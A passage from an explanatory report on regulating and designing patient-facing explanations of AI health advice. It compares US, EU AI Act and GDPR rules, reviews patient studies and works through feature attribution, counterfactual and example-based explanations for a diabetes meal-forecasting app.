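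In September 2026, MedTech Dive still described the feature as outside FDA review. Dexcom's assessment is not an FDA ruling, so another company would have to make its own assessment or ask the agency.

### Drug companies' apps and FDA's discussion paper

Different rules apply if a drug company offers the app. In October 2026 FDA finalised guidance on apps used alongside prescription medicines. According to RAPS's *FDA finalizes guidance on prescription drug apps*, it covers how drug companies develop, distribute and label such software, including dose reminders, symptom trackers and health coaching tools. The 2023 draft treated what these apps show users as a form of drug labelling. Under that approach, if the maker of Ana's insulin supplied her app, the explanation on her screen would have to meet the rules for statements about the drug, including the ban on misleading statements.

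The document that comes closest to the subject of patient explanations has no legal force. It is an FDA discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, published in August 2026 and open for comments until 19 October. FDA states that the paper is neither draft nor final guidance, proposes no policy and doesn't address whether the agency has the legal power to do what the paper describes.

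FDA's discussion paper sketches a grid for judging risk. One axis runs from giving information, through directing someone to act, to acting without supervision. The other is how badly a wrong output could hurt someone who relies on it. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), a consultancy's summary, gives FDA's examples. Suggesting hydrocortisone for poison ivy is low on the grid, while telling someone how to adjust their long-acting insulin is high, even though both only provide information.

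FDA says the same function may carry more risk when patients use it, because they may be less able to judge whether an output is reliable. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) connects this to the decision-support exclusion, which also depends on whether the user knows enough to evaluate the advice. The skin-photo experiments in the previous section support FDA's concern, since lay people followed wrong predictions that physicians mostly resisted.

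Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026) reports that, in FDA's view, an output can become more directive as it becomes more specific, personal or focused on action, even without words such as "should" or "recommend". Adding "talk to your doctor" may not make it less directive. A conversation can also drift from general information into instructions.

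Ana's text, "Eating half of the rice gives you about a 7 in 10 chance of staying below 180", contains no instruction, but on FDA's reasoning it directs action because it is about her, her meal and something she can do in the next minute. The line about following her care plan doesn't change that. Builders might protect themselves by making their text less specific, but that would make it less useful to Ana. They would serve her better by accepting the higher classification and keeping the specific sentence.

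FDA is also considering a set of tests modelled on how medicine assesses doctors. Innolitics lists one for communication, which covers health literacy and users' tendency to over-rely on automated advice, and another for calibration, which counts false confidence as a safety failure. If FDA adopted these, reviewers would look at whether an answer was correct and how well patients could use it. The agency asks whether it could accept more uncertainty before a product goes on sale in return for closer monitoring afterwards.

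None of this settles which products are devices. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) notes that FDA's discussion paper does not answer that question and that formal policy could be months or years away. FDA published a similar paper on AI devices in 2019, and the main guidance followed years later. FDA's generative AI paper has so far drawn more than 500 comments, according to RAPS's *GenAI*. Reuter's *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* (2026) reports that they came from patients, providers and device companies.

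### The EU Medical Device Regulation: Ana as a user

In the European Union, the Medical Device Regulation of 2017 defines a device much as US law does, by the purpose its maker gives it. Software for diagnosing, monitoring, predicting or treating disease is a device, but software for lifestyle and well-being is not. The regulation sorts devices by risk into classes I, IIa, IIb and III. Under Rule 11, software that provides information for decisions about diagnosis or treatment belongs in class IIa. It moves up to IIb if a wrong decision could seriously worsen someone's health, and to III if a wrong decision could cause death or irreversible harm. From class IIa upwards, an independent body has to assess the device before sale.

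Ana is a user under this regulation, which defines a user as any health professional or lay person who uses a device. The regulation also sets specific duties towards lay users like her. The maker must take account of the skills and means available to them and of the ways their surroundings may vary. It must also reduce, as far as possible, the risk that they misinterpret the results. The instructions must be easy for them to understand and apply, and must say when to consult a health professional. Where appropriate, the device must let them check that it is working properly when they use it, and must warn them if it has failed to give a valid result.

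These duties do not mention AI or explanations, but they affect both. If people regularly misread a forecast of 178 as a promise to stay under 180, the maker has to address this, and stating the odds is an obvious remedy. The question "Is this rice?" at the top of Ana's text is a good example of a check at the moment of use. An assessor could reasonably ask a maker why its app lacks such a check.

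### The AI Act: Ana as nobody in particular

People often claim that the EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires medical AI to explain its output to users. They base this on Article 13, which requires high-risk AI systems to be transparent enough for people to interpret their output and use it appropriately. Medical devices that contain AI are high-risk if they need an independent assessment, so Article 13 will apply to most serious medical AI.

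However, Article 13 is meant for "deployers", which Article 3 defines as people or organisations that use an AI system under their authority, except in a personal, non-professional activity. A hospital that uses AI to read scans is therefore a deployer, but Ana, who uses an app at home, is not. The confusion probably comes from the Commission's original 2021 proposal, which called deployers "users" and excluded private use in the same way. Anyone who read that Article 13 helps "users" interpret an AI's output could easily have thought this meant patients.

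If a clinic ran Ana's app as part of her care, the clinic would be the deployer and would receive instructions covering the system's accuracy, its limits and, where applicable, how to interpret its output. The Act leaves open how much of this information Ana would receive. If she bought the app herself, there might be no deployer at all. The wording of Article 13 doesn't support extending it to whoever reads the output in that case. The argument for doing so is that the maker still has to design a transparent system, which makes sense as policy.

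Article 86 looks more promising because it gives people affected by a decision a right to have the deployer explain the AI's role and the main elements of the decision. The right covers only decisions with legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful, and only systems listed in the Act's Annex III. Medical devices get their high-risk status from a different annex, but Annex III does include AI that prices health insurance and AI that sorts patients in emergency care. Ana could therefore demand an explanation from an insurer that used AI to set her premium, but not for her app's advice on what to eat.

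Article 50 does cover Ana. It requires providers of systems that interact directly with people to make sure those people know they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious. Providers of systems that generate text, images or sound must also mark the output in a form that machines can detect. Both duties concern where the content comes from, so a provider can comply with Article 50 even if its chatbot gives Ana no reason for its advice, or a false one.

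Article 50 has applied since 2 August 2026, but the 2026 amendments, known as the Digital Omnibus, gave providers of generative systems already on the market until 2 December 2026 to start marking the systems' output. The amendments also postponed the high-risk rules, from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and from August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices. A separate Commission proposal from December 2025 would go further and stop most of the high-risk rules from applying directly to medical devices. Builders should therefore check the current text before planning around Article 13.

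### Data protection law and the right to reasons

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to any company that processes Ana's data, whether or not its app is a medical device. Article 15 lets her ask for a copy of her data. It also entitles her to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in decisions covered by Article 22, which are those made solely by automated means that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person.

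In February 2025, the EU Court of Justice ruled in case C-203/22 on what such information must contain. A mobile phone company had refused an Austrian customer a contract costing €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment. The Court held that she was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data to reach the result. The explanation must be concise and intelligible, so a complex formula or a detailed description of every step would not be enough. If the company claims that the explanation would reveal trade secrets, it must give the information to the regulator or court, which weighs the interests on both sides.

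The Court suggested that a company might meet the standard by telling people how far a change in their data would have led to a different result. This is a counterfactual explanation, like telling Ana how halving the rice would change her forecast. The word "actually" also in effect makes faithfulness a requirement, so fluent reasons that a language model made up afterwards would not be enough.

Ana probably cannot use this ruling against her own app, because it concerned a decision the phone company made about a customer, while her app only makes suggestions and leaves the decision to her. An earlier judgment about credit scores held that a score can itself count as a decision when a third party relies heavily on it. That could help Ana if an insurer used her glucose scores, but less so if she relies on them herself. She would have a much stronger case if a system changed the dose on her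 insulin pump by itself. Even then, Article 15 works on request and companies normally have a month to reply, so an explanation could come too late to help her at dinner.

### Three versions of Ana's app

These rules give different results for three versions of the app. The first encourages Ana to take an evening walk and uses no glucose data. The second, the running example, forecasts tonight's glucose peak from her sensor and suggests changes to her meal. The third tells her how much insulin to take.

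| Version | United States | EU Medical Device Regulation | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walking tips | Not a device, or a device under enforcement discretion if it mentions diabetes in the approved wording | Not a device if its purpose is well-being | Not high-risk |
| Food advice from glucose readings | A device; whether FDA would require a submission is uncertain | A device, probably class IIa or IIb | High-risk from August 2028 |
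| Insulin doses | A device that FDA intends to oversee | A device, class IIb or III | High-risk from August 2028 |

The walking tips stay in the top row only if they are general, such as "A walk after dinner is a healthy habit." A tip such as "Walk for 15 minutes to bring tonight's peak from 205 to 178" belongs in the row below, because it interprets sensor readings for a person with diabetes and compares the result with a clinical target. A software update, or even a new sentence in an advertisement, can move the app from one row to the other.

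The food advice is the hardest to classify. Under the text of the US guidance, it can't be a wellness product, because it helps manage a disease and relies on a sensor that pierces the skin. Its maker could argue that "eat half the rice" is self-management without a specific treatment suggestion, which FDA tolerates under its mobile apps policy, and could point to Dexcom. But Ana's app predicts a clinical value for a particular meal and gives the odds for each choice, so it goes much further than weekly tips. I would expect a careful maker to ask FDA before launch. The app is easier to classify in Europe, because predicting glucose to manage diabetes is a medical purpose. Its class depends on how much harm bad advice could do, and is higher if users take drugs that can cause dangerously low glucose.

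Software that calculates a diabetic patient's mealtime insulin dose is almost certainly a device, because FDA lists it among its examples. A maker who wants to use a language model for this has few precedents. The US health department told MedTech Dive that FDA had authorised more than 1,500 devices with AI in them but none that used generative AI. Innolitics, however, cites the clearance in December 2025 of UpDoc, a product for following up patients between visits, as proof that FDA will accept a language model in a narrow role. It describes the product as a conversation wrapped around a fixed protocol. Whether that counts as a generative AI device may depend on the definition, but the design also makes advice easier to explain. If a fixed rule sets the dose, the app can explain the dose accurately by stating the rule.

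### Where the law leaves a gap

US and EU law both assume that someone stands between the AI and the patient. US law calls for a basis that a doctor can review, and the EU AI Act calls for output that a deployer can interpret. When Ana reads the advice alone, the person these rules were meant to inform is missing, so the duty to explain no longer applies. The EU Medical Device Regulation does better because it treats her as a user, but it requires only instructions she can understand and a low risk of misreading, not the reasons for tonight's advice.

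Even fewer rules cover general chatbots. MedTech Dive reports that the FDA doesn't currently oversee commercial chatbots, and in the EU a chatbot is a medical device only if its maker gives it a medical purpose. If Ana asks one about her rice, it can give her the same advice as her app, using the same glucose readings if she has connected them. In Europe its provider must tell her that it is an AI. No rule specific to medical software requires anyone to check that its answer is safe for someone with diabetes, or to tell her what it left out.

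Makers who want to do more than the minimum can borrow from rules written for others. FDA's advice on decision support covers inputs, missing data and limits, and makers can use it as a checklist for patient explanations if they rewrite it in language patients understand. The Court of Justice's test adds that the reasons given must be the ones the system applied. The Medical Device Regulation provides the aim of keeping lay people from misinterpreting the result. None of these texts specifies which facts Ana would need to avoid misinterpreting hers, so makers have to find out from patients.

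## Finding out what patients need explained

If the law leaves makers to work out which facts patients need, the obvious way to do so is to ask patients. Some researchers doubt that patients need explanations of AI advice at all, and their objections affect which explanations are worth asking about.

### Reasons or proof?

Amann, Blasimme and colleagues (2020), in *Explainability for artificial intelligence in healthcare*, argue that patients need reasons to choose for themselves. Consent means little unless the patient understands what they are agreeing to, and a doctor who relies on an opaque system can't explain how it reached its recommendation. The patient may also not know what goal the system was designed for. A tool built to maximise survival can steer people towards treatments that someone who mainly wants to avoid suffering would refuse. Ana's app is designed to keep her blood glucose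 below 180 mg/dL. On a family birthday she might accept a higher peak, but only if she knows that the advice is based on that target.

Explanations can also expose mistakes, mainly systematic ones. Arbelaez Ossa, Starke and colleagues (2022), in *Re-focusing explainability in medicine*, retell the case of a model that predicted deaths from pneumonia. It rated people with asthma as low risk because hospitals had often sent them straight to intensive care, where treatment saved them. Doctors who followed the model when deciding whom to admit would have sent some of the most vulnerable patients home. The pattern in the data was real, and only someone who knew how the hospitals had treated those patients could see the danger.

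The opposing view is that a trial showing that a tool works protects patients better than an explanation of why it should. Medicine has always used treatments that nobody could explain. Doctors used general anaesthesia, and prescribed aspirin for pain, for decades before anyone understood how either worked. Plausible explanations have also harmed patients. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because they believed that removing as much tissue as possible would stop breast cancer returning, until trials showed that they were wrong.

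Babic, Gerke and colleagues add a technical objection in *Science* in 2021. Explanations of an opaque model usually come from a second, simpler model that imitates the first. The imitation cannot be perfect, because a perfect one would make the original unnecessary, so its explanations may not reflect how the original works. Two almost identical inputs can also produce quite different explanations. The user is left with "ersatz understanding", a false impression of knowing how the model works. Babic and colleagues would rather have regulators ask for clinical trials that show how a device performs when its intended users operate it.

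A trial measures how people did on average, so Ana can't learn from it that the app has mistaken cauliflower for rice tonight. An accurate tool is also useless if people ignore it. Hildt (2025), in *What Is the Role of Explainability in Medical Artificial Intelligence?*, describes a Danish model that analysed emergency calls and recognised cardiac arrests faster than dispatchers did. In a randomised trial, dispatchers who received its alerts did not identify significantly more arrests than dispatchers working alone. They may have disregarded the alerts because the model gave no reasons or because it raised many false alarms, but nobody studied their motives. *The virtues of interpretable Medical AI* replies to critics who call the preference for understandable models a "lethal prejudice". It argues that clinicians may prefer such models even when they are less accurate, and that designers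 should take that preference seriously.

The argument from choice also has a gap, because it assumes that the reader can judge the reasons. Amann and colleagues rely on a clinician to interpret them for the patient, but Ana has no clinician with her. In the skin-photo experiment described earlier, lay people who read reasons followed wrong predictions more often.

The two sides disagree less than they seem to. Babic and colleagues object to a legal requirement that opaque models come with after-the-fact explanations. They accept models simple enough to read directly, and want only those used for decisions such as who gets a scarce dialysis machine. They also suggest letting people rerun a model with different inputs. Ana's "with half the rice, 170" is such a rerun, because the figure comes from the forecasting model itself. "The rice raised your forecast most" deserves more suspicion because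 it may come from a second model that imitates the forecasting model.

Hildt calls the dispute unresolved, partly because there is little data. A maker can still act on both arguments by testing the tool together with its explanations, and by favouring reasons that a patient can check or use to make a choice.

### What patients ask for

Patients want to know whether advice fits them. *Between Knowledge and Care* (Chen, Meng and colleagues, 2026) studied 21 people with type 2 diabetes in northern China who already used AI chatbots. They wrote down 784 questions they had asked the chatbots, either copied or paraphrased from memory. The questions covered facts about diabetes, diet, exercise, how to take medication and interpret its effects, complications, and daily life and mood. On a ten-point scale, participants gave the chatbots 9.05 for convenience but 5.62 for personalisation and 5.10 for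 psychological support. In interviews, they asked for answers that took account of their other illnesses, their usual food and what they could afford. They also wanted to see sources, such as official guidelines, and to connect their own sensors.

This evidence suggests what to investigate further, but it is not a survey. An earlier version of the study (Meng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes the work with patients as groundwork for a physician evaluation, not as a source of separate findings.

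People with diabetes in a British project also cared more about what was useful to them than about how the system worked. Eardley, Soubutts and colleagues (2021), in *Explaining complex machine learning platforms to members of the general public*, studied SPHERE, a set of home sensors whose software works out a household's daily activities. They first interviewed eight of the people who built and ran it. They then tested three alternative explanations each of a sensor, the collection of training data and the machine learning on nine people, six with type 2 diabetes and three who lived with someone who had it. Participants found the most technical version of each too complex, frightening or off-putting. They also had no use for details about jobs that a technician would do, such as fitting the sensors.

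The team combined the preferred parts into one document and tested it. Readers broadly understood what the system collected and how, but still wanted to know why it would be useful to them as people with diabetes. The document was a disclosure about the whole system, meant to help people decide whether to install it. Someone deciding what to eat for dinner might want different information, but usefulness would probably matter at least as much to them.

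Reasons for the advice and confirmation from a human come up most in a study from Bangladesh. Islam, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *A Proposed Participatory Framework for Explainable AI in mHealth*, asked 137 people to check a real symptom or health concern with one of three apps (Ada, WebMD or Symptomate) and fill in a survey. Only 39% recognised the term "explainable AI", but the survey told everyone in everyday words that an explainable app that suggests flu tells you which symptoms led to the suggestion. One participant complained that the app had named a condition without saying how or why. Others asked for the studies behind a recommendation, its risks and benefits, or a live chat with a doctor.

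The survey asked what would make the suggestions "more explainable or trustworthy", so people were likely to name explanations. The ratings are also hard to interpret, because they did not differ significantly between the apps even though Islam and colleagues class Ada as highly explainable and WebMD as barely explainable. Either the groups were too small to show a difference, or users were rating something other than the reasoning on the screen.

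In a review of health apps by He and colleagues, ten of the 32 studies found explanations insufficient and three found them inappropriate. One of the ten, by Su and colleagues, examined how 40 popular health apps described their AI and how consumers saw those apps. According to the review, that study and three others found that people who get too little explanation doubt whether an app is useful, accurate or safe. But two studies found that too much detail overloads users and can lead them to ignore the advice. When Zhang and colleagues interviewed patients about AI explanations of X-ray and scan reports, the patients dismissed poor explanations as "a bunch of crap" and went to check elsewhere.

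The review also lists ten things that users may want explained:

- which data went in
- what the result means
- how the system works
- how well it works
- why it gave this result
- what it would say if the data were different
- who is responsible for it
- whether regulators or researchers have approved it
- how other people have got on with it
- what the technical terms mean

The list is useful, but six of its ten items, including "why", come from a single study, in which He, Hong and colleagues built a library of user needs and used it to design a system that explains heart-rhythm recordings to lay people. The same researcher led that study and the review. "What if" questions can also create a business problem, according to the heart-rhythm study. If users can edit the data freely, one person can enter several people's recordings and pay once. Ana's app could avoid this by letting her change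 tonight's portion but not her glucose history.

Asking patients what they want explained can miss what they need, because people can't ask about a danger they don't know exists. Chen and colleagues found that patients asked about drug effects and doses without being aware of interactions or of risks from their other illnesses. Seven physicians then scored four chatbots on 66 of the patients' questions. Answers to factual questions averaged 99.2 out of 120, and answers to questions about taking medication averaged 88.4. The chatbots are now old, so the scores matter less than the omissions the physicians noticed in answers that a patient would probably have found satisfactory. One answer about very-low-carbohydrate diets failed to say clearly that people with kidney disease should avoid them, and another, about low blood sugar, left out when to eat sugar and when to call for help.

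### Whose needs the studies miss

These studies say little about the people most likely to struggle with an explanation.

| Study | Participants | Ages | Who is missing or rare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | 21 people with type 2 diabetes who already used chatbots | 33 to 65 | Over-65s, and anyone diagnosed within the past year |
| Eardley and colleagues | 9 people with type 2 diabetes or living with someone who had it | 25 to 74 | Too few people to compare any groups |
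| Islam and colleagues | 137 users of symptom checkers | 68% aged 18 to 24 | Over-40s (four people), people without higher education, and people who don't read English |

Islam and colleagues report that trust varied with education. People who had completed an undergraduate degree gave the lowest average rating, 3.14 out of 5, compared with 3.66 for current undergraduates. Postgraduates have also finished a degree but averaged 3.85, which doesn't fit the researchers' suggestion that finishing one makes people more critical. The 3.14 average also comes from only 14 people. Education explained about 6% of the variation in ratings. The study found no difference by age, but only four participants were over 40, so it was unlikely to detect one.

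Experience may matter more. In written comments analysed by Islam and colleagues, first-time users seemed more forgiving, while experienced users seemed to expect deeper explanations and medical validation. However, ratings did not differ significantly by frequency of use.

The best clue about age is Bhattacharya's dashboard study, in which most patients over 50 could not justify the action they chose. Health literacy is harder to assess. Chen's participants included seven people with primary schooling or none, but the study does not report their wishes separately. Schooling is also only a rough guide to health literacy, since someone who left school early may know a great deal about diabetes after living with it for 20 years.

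### Running a needs study

Because published studies leave these gaps, a maker has to do some of the work again with its own users.

**Whom to recruit.** Volunteers who are easy to recruit will mostly be confident app users. For example, *Users' Perceptions and Trust in AI in Direct-to-Consumer mHealth* (Ryan, Hogg and colleagues, 2025) draws on video interviews with 21 people, all of whom had used health apps before. It is safer to set a number for each group in advance: people with low health literacy, people over 65, the newly diagnosed and long-standing users. The sample should also include people who tried the tool and gave up, since they may have stopped because it failed to explain something.

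Interviewing eight people per group is a reasonable start. If one person in four in a group has a particular need and mentions it when asked, the chance of hearing about it at least once is about 90% with eight interviews (1 − 0.75⁸) but only 58% with three. Four groups of eight require 32 interviews, or fewer if some people belong to two groups.

**Interviews.** Most patients can say what they would ask about their own dinner, but few know whether they want feature attribution. The interviewer shows a mock-up of the advice, ideally with the person's own meals and readings, and asks what they would want to know before following it. The interviewer then shows prepared questions, written in plain words from a list like the review's ten. These come second because seeing them first would prompt people to ask questions they hadn't thought of themselves.

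The interviewer should then repeat the exercise with advice that is visibly wrong, such as a forecast for rice when the plate holds cauliflower. Arbelaez Ossa and colleagues cite interviews in which doctors wanted fuller explanations when a prediction clashed with their own judgement, and patients may well want the same.

**Ranking.** Each question goes on a card. Participants choose the three they would want answered at the table and set aside any they would not miss, which shows where the tool can save space. The maker should count the choices by group before adding them up. For example, if seven of the eight newly diagnosed people choose "What does 205 mean?" but only two of the other 24 do, the overall share is 28%. The question would rank low on a combined list, even though the newly diagnosed can't use the other answers without it.

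**Adapting the sessions.** For people with low health literacy, the interviewer can read the cards aloud, use photos of food and ask them to explain the advice in their own words. Asking whether the advice is clear isn't enough, because patients' difficulties didn't show up in their clarity ratings in Bhattacharya's study. Older participants should use their own phones with their usual text size, at home if possible.

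Newly diagnosed people may need two interviews, one soon after diagnosis and another a few months later, once they know the basic vocabulary. Tone also matters to them. Users of the heart-rhythm system found it cold when it explained a condition in terms of its severity, and Chen's participants said chatbot replies to their anxiety were robotic.

Finally, clinicians should read the proposed answers and mark any danger that no patient asked about. The explanation should include these dangers even if they came last in every ranking.

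### A checklist, and Ana's answers

The studies support most of the questions below, some more strongly than others. The middle column gives the evidence for each. Ana's answers assume that her care team set her target.

| Question | Basis | Answer for Ana |
|---|---|---|
| Why me? | Patients ask for it in several studies | "The rice on your plate is the main reason your glucose will probably go above your target of 180." |
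| Why now? | Design judgement; none of these studies tested it | "You can still change the portion. Once you have eaten, only the walk is left." |
| From which of my data? | Patients ask for it | "From your photo and your glucose before dinner. Alcohol and changes in medication are not included." |
| How sure? | Patients ask how well a tool works, but the studies don't settle which wording helps | "If you eat all the rice, you have about a 1 in 10 chance of staying below 180. With half, it is about 7 in 10." |
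| What if I cannot? | Indirect; patients want advice that fits their means and other illnesses | "Leaving just a quarter of the rice raises your chance to about 1 in 3." |
| Who says so? | Patients ask for sources | "Your care team set your target. The app made the forecast, and no doctor has checked it." |
| When should I call someone? | Patients ask for next steps, and physicians noticed when they were missing | "If you feel shaky, check your glucose and follow your care plan for lows. You went above 180 after 9 of your last 14 dinners, so raise this at your next appointment." |

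The answer to "What if I cannot?" uses the same model as the rest of Ana's case. If the effect is proportional to the portion, leaving a quarter of the rice lowers the forecast from 205 to about 187. That is still above her target of 180, but because the forecast has a typical error of 20, she would stay below the target about 35% of the time, compared with 11% if she ate all the rice. An app that suggests only "half the rice" doesn't tell her that leaving a quarter would also help.

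"Patients ask for it" means only that patients say they want the answer. No study here shows that the answer helps them make better decisions. Answering "Why me?" is the riskiest, because a convincing personal reason can lead someone to overlook a mistake. That is why the question "Is this rice?" still comes before Ana's answer.

Seven answers are too many for a phone at mealtime. Before she eats, Ana needs the reason, the odds, the smaller portion and the warning about alcohol, which would otherwise be hidden in the answer about her data. The sources and the 14-dinner pattern can wait until she asks or has finished eating. The advice for lows has to be available whenever she might go for the walk. This order is a guess, and a ranking task could show that it is wrong. The first round of interviews should cover "Why now?", because makers have no published answer to start from.

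## Choosing the form of the explanation

Ana may want to know why her forecast is so high or what to do about it. A list of causes doesn't answer the second question.

Designers of clinicians' tools can look up which forms of explanation work in which settings. *Design Patterns of Human-AI Interfaces in Healthcare* (Sheng, Shi and colleagues, 2025) reviews 43 published systems and describes 12 reusable patterns for arranging predictions, explanations and patient data on a screen. It excludes tools for patients because their aims are very different. Designers of patient tools have to work from a smaller set of studies and from what each form of explanation can compute.

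### Feature attribution: dividing up the forecast

Feature attribution divides the difference between the user's forecast and an average forecast among the inputs. Ana's app forecasts a peak of 165 mg/dL for an average dinner and 205 mg/dL for tonight's, so the difference to divide is 40 mg/dL.

| Input | Effect on the forecast (mg/dL) |
|---|---|
| Average forecast | 165 |
| Large portion of rice | +28 |
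| Late meal | +7 |
| Short sleep | +5 |
| Tonight's forecast | 205 |

SHAP, the method behind the charts that the Slovenian healthcare workers found too complex, calculates such amounts in steps. It starts with the average dinner, replaces its values with Ana's one at a time and records how much the forecast changes each time. When inputs affect one another, these changes depend on the order of the replacements, so SHAP averages them over every possible order.

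Suppose the average dinner has 95 g of cooked rice, eaten at the usual hour after a normal night's sleep, and Ana is eating 175 g late tonight. In her app's model, each gram of rice adds 0.3 mg/dL at the usual hour but 0.4 late in the evening. If SHAP swaps in her rice before the late hour, the extra 80 g adds 24 mg/dL. If it swaps in the late hour first, the rice adds 32. Each happens in half of the possible orders, so SHAP credits the rice with the average, 28. The late hour adds 3 to a dinner with the average portion and 11 to one with Ana's, so it gets 7. Sleep doesn't interact with the other two, so it gets 5 in any order. Three inputs have only six orders, but ten have more than 3.6 million, so software relies on sampling or shortcuts.

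Attribution explains why Ana's forecast is higher than usual by showing which of her data mattered. It doesn't show her what to do, and she can no longer change the hour or last night's sleep. Walking contributes nothing to the gap because neither the average dinner in this example nor tonight's so far includes a walk. The list therefore leaves it out, even though a 15-minute walk would lower the forecast by 27.

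Even the figure for rice is misleading as advice. Halving Ana's portion lowers the forecast by 35, from 205 to 170, but she could take the figure to mean that eating less rice would lower it by at most 28. Cutting her portion to the average of 95 g lowers the forecast by 80 × 0.4 = 32. That is 4 more than the rice's share, because SHAP assigned half of the extra effect of eating rice late to the late hour. Halving her portion takes it to 87.5 g, and the last 7.5 g lowers the forecast by another 3, for a total of 35.

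If Ana halved the rice, a new attribution would show rice *lowering* her forecast by about 3, because she would be eating less of it than average. A reader could easily conclude that rice is good for her glucose. The attribution also depends on which average the app uses. If the app compared tonight with Ana's own rice dinners, and she always ate 175 g, the attribution for rice would be zero.

Patients may still like this form. In an early test of a coaching app for chronic pain, most users favoured a display of feature importance because it gave them an overview. In a later study of the same app, Szymanski, Conati and colleagues found that some users thought the display summarised what they had typed in and did not recognise it as an explanation (*Designing and Personalising Hybrid Multi-Modal Health Explanations for Lay Users*).

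Ana gets most of the value from one sentence: "The rice is the main reason your forecast is higher than usual." The table of amounts can go behind a button for anyone who wants it.

### Counterfactual explanations: searching for a change

A counterfactual explanation comes from a search for the nearest change that reaches the target. If *x* stands for tonight's inputs and *f*(*x*) for the forecast, the search looks for changed inputs *x*′ that solve this problem:

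minimise *d*(*x*, *x*′), subject to *f*(*x*′) ≤ 180 and *x*′ in *A*

Here *d* measures the size of the change, and *A* is the set of inputs Ana could still bring about. She can change the portion and the walk, but not the hour or last night's sleep.

Suppose Ana leaves out *g* grams of rice and walks for *m* minutes. If the effect of a walk is proportional to its length and the two effects add up, her forecast is 205 − 0.4*g* − 1.8*m*. To lower it by 25, she needs to leave out 62.5 g of rice or walk for about 14 minutes. Which of these is nearer depends on how *d* weighs grams against minutes. A minute of walking lowers the forecast as much as leaving out 4.5 g of rice, so the search picks the walk if the developer has decided that a minute of walking is less of a burden for Ana than leaving out 4.5 g of rice. Someone with a bad knee would set the weights differently. An app can avoid deciding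 for her by showing the best option of each kind.

A forecast of exactly 180 gives Ana only even odds of staying below 180, so the developer can make the search aim lower. For an 80% chance, the forecast has to be about 163, which means leaving out 60% of the rice. That is a lot to ask at dinner, and the app should show her that a better chance of staying below 180 means giving up more rice.

#### How the search produces bad advice

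The search uses only the inputs in the model. *Show Me How* (Bhattacharya, Vanherwegen and Verbert, 2025) describes how an algorithm might recommend intensive outdoor running to an 80-year-old with heart disease to lower the risk of diabetes. Because many algorithms treat inputs as independent, one might also advise an overweight young person to exercise less. Ana could get similarly bad advice. Alcohol can lower blood glucose, so if the maker added it to the model, the nearest change might be to drink a glass of wine, which is dangerous advice for someone on insulin.

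Limiting the search to things a person can change would not prevent this, since Ana can choose to drink wine. Bhattacharya and colleagues therefore add guardrails, fixed rules that check each suggestion against common medical sense before anyone sees it. For Ana, the rules might forbid any suggestion to drink alcohol, skip a meal or change a dose.

Guardrails can't fix a forecasting model that has learned the wrong causes. If the people in its training data who walked after dinner were also fitter, the model may attribute the effect of their fitness to the walk. The statement "with a walk, your forecast would be 178" would then describe the model's output accurately but be too optimistic about Ana's actual glucose. Her record includes only two walks after rice, too few to show whether the forecast is right for her.

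#### Counterfactuals with a chatbot

Bhattacharya and colleagues tested whether a conversation could make counterfactuals more practical. They trained a model to predict heart disease on a large US health survey and connected it to a chatbot running on GPT-4 Turbo. Users could ask what drove a risk score, how to lower it and what would happen if they made a particular change. They could also reject a suggestion as impractical and get another. The prediction model was 91.4% accurate, but this is weak evidence that it predicts well, because most people in such a survey don't have heart disease and a model that always predicted "no" would also score well.

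The 34 participants, whose average age was 28, came mainly from online heart disease groups and a Pilates studio in Belgium. They played the part of patients using sample records. Twenty-eight could say what drove a risk score, 32 found ways to lower it and 30 worked out the effect of a given change. The study had no group with plain counterfactuals, so its results can't be used to tell how much the chatbot added.

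The comparison between experienced and novice users is more informative. The 20 participants who had used chatbots before scored about 19% higher on the tasks than the 14 novices, a significant difference. Thirteen of the experienced users checked the chatbot's suggestions against the charts beside it, compared with four of the novices. The novices mostly thanked the chatbot or agreed with it, and they trusted it at least as much as the experienced users did. If this pattern holds for older patients, those who most need to question a suggestion will be the least likely to do so.

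For Ana, a sentence such as "With half the rice, your forecast peak would be 170 instead of 205" directly answers "What can I do?" If the app runs the search again, a sentence of this kind can also answer "What if I can't?" It doesn't explain why the forecast was high, and it still needs to be shown with the odds.

### Example-based explanations: finding similar dinners

An example-based explanation needs a measure of similarity. The app describes each past dinner by the same inputs as tonight's, calculates how similar each one is to tonight's, and shows the closest few with their results. This is one of the simplest methods in machine learning, and which dinners it shows depends almost entirely on the measure.

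*An Explanation Interface for Healthy Food Recommendations in a Real-Life Workplace Deployment* (De Croon, 2025) describes an app that came close to this form. It recommended meals in company restaurants, and a "why" button showed three reasons: how the meal fitted the user's nutritional needs, how it resembled meals they had ordered or liked, and how popular it was with similar users. To match meals to past orders, the app used cosine similarity, which compares the proportions in two lists of numbers and ignores their overall size. This does little harm when matching meals by taste, but it would be a serious fault when matching them by their effect on glucose, because a small plate of rice and a large one could count as the same dinner.

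Of the 136 employees who used the app in the main trial, 41 stayed for the full seven weeks and completed the final questionnaire. Thirty-two of the 41 said they understood why the app recommended meals to them, but only 22 felt the recommendations matched their tastes. The trial had no comparison group, and those who stayed were the most motivated.

One of the app's notes gave users the weights behind their recommendations, which were 65% for nutritional profile, 25% for past choices and 10% for popularity. Those weights are the same for every meal and every user, so the note is a disclosure of how the app works in general. A user learns very little from it about why today's soup came top.

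Examples are the best form for answering "Has this happened to me before?" They show measured results, which Ana can check against her own memory and which don't depend on the forecast being right. But examples can mislead when they are few or selectively chosen. If the app shows only the two nearest dinners, both with readings above 200, she won't learn that another rice dinner went well. In the skin-photo experiment, every example had the same label as the AI's prediction, so none could contradict it. Ana's app should choose dinners by what was on the plate and count all the close matches, whatever their results.

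New users have no history. The restaurant app collected orders for two weeks before it could draw on similar users. Other people's dinners are weaker evidence for Ana because their bodies and medication may differ from hers. Her app would do better to leave out this form of explanation until she has recorded enough dinners of her own.

Her explanation could read: "You went above 180 after 7 of your last 8 dinners with rice."

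### Rule-based explanations: stating the condition

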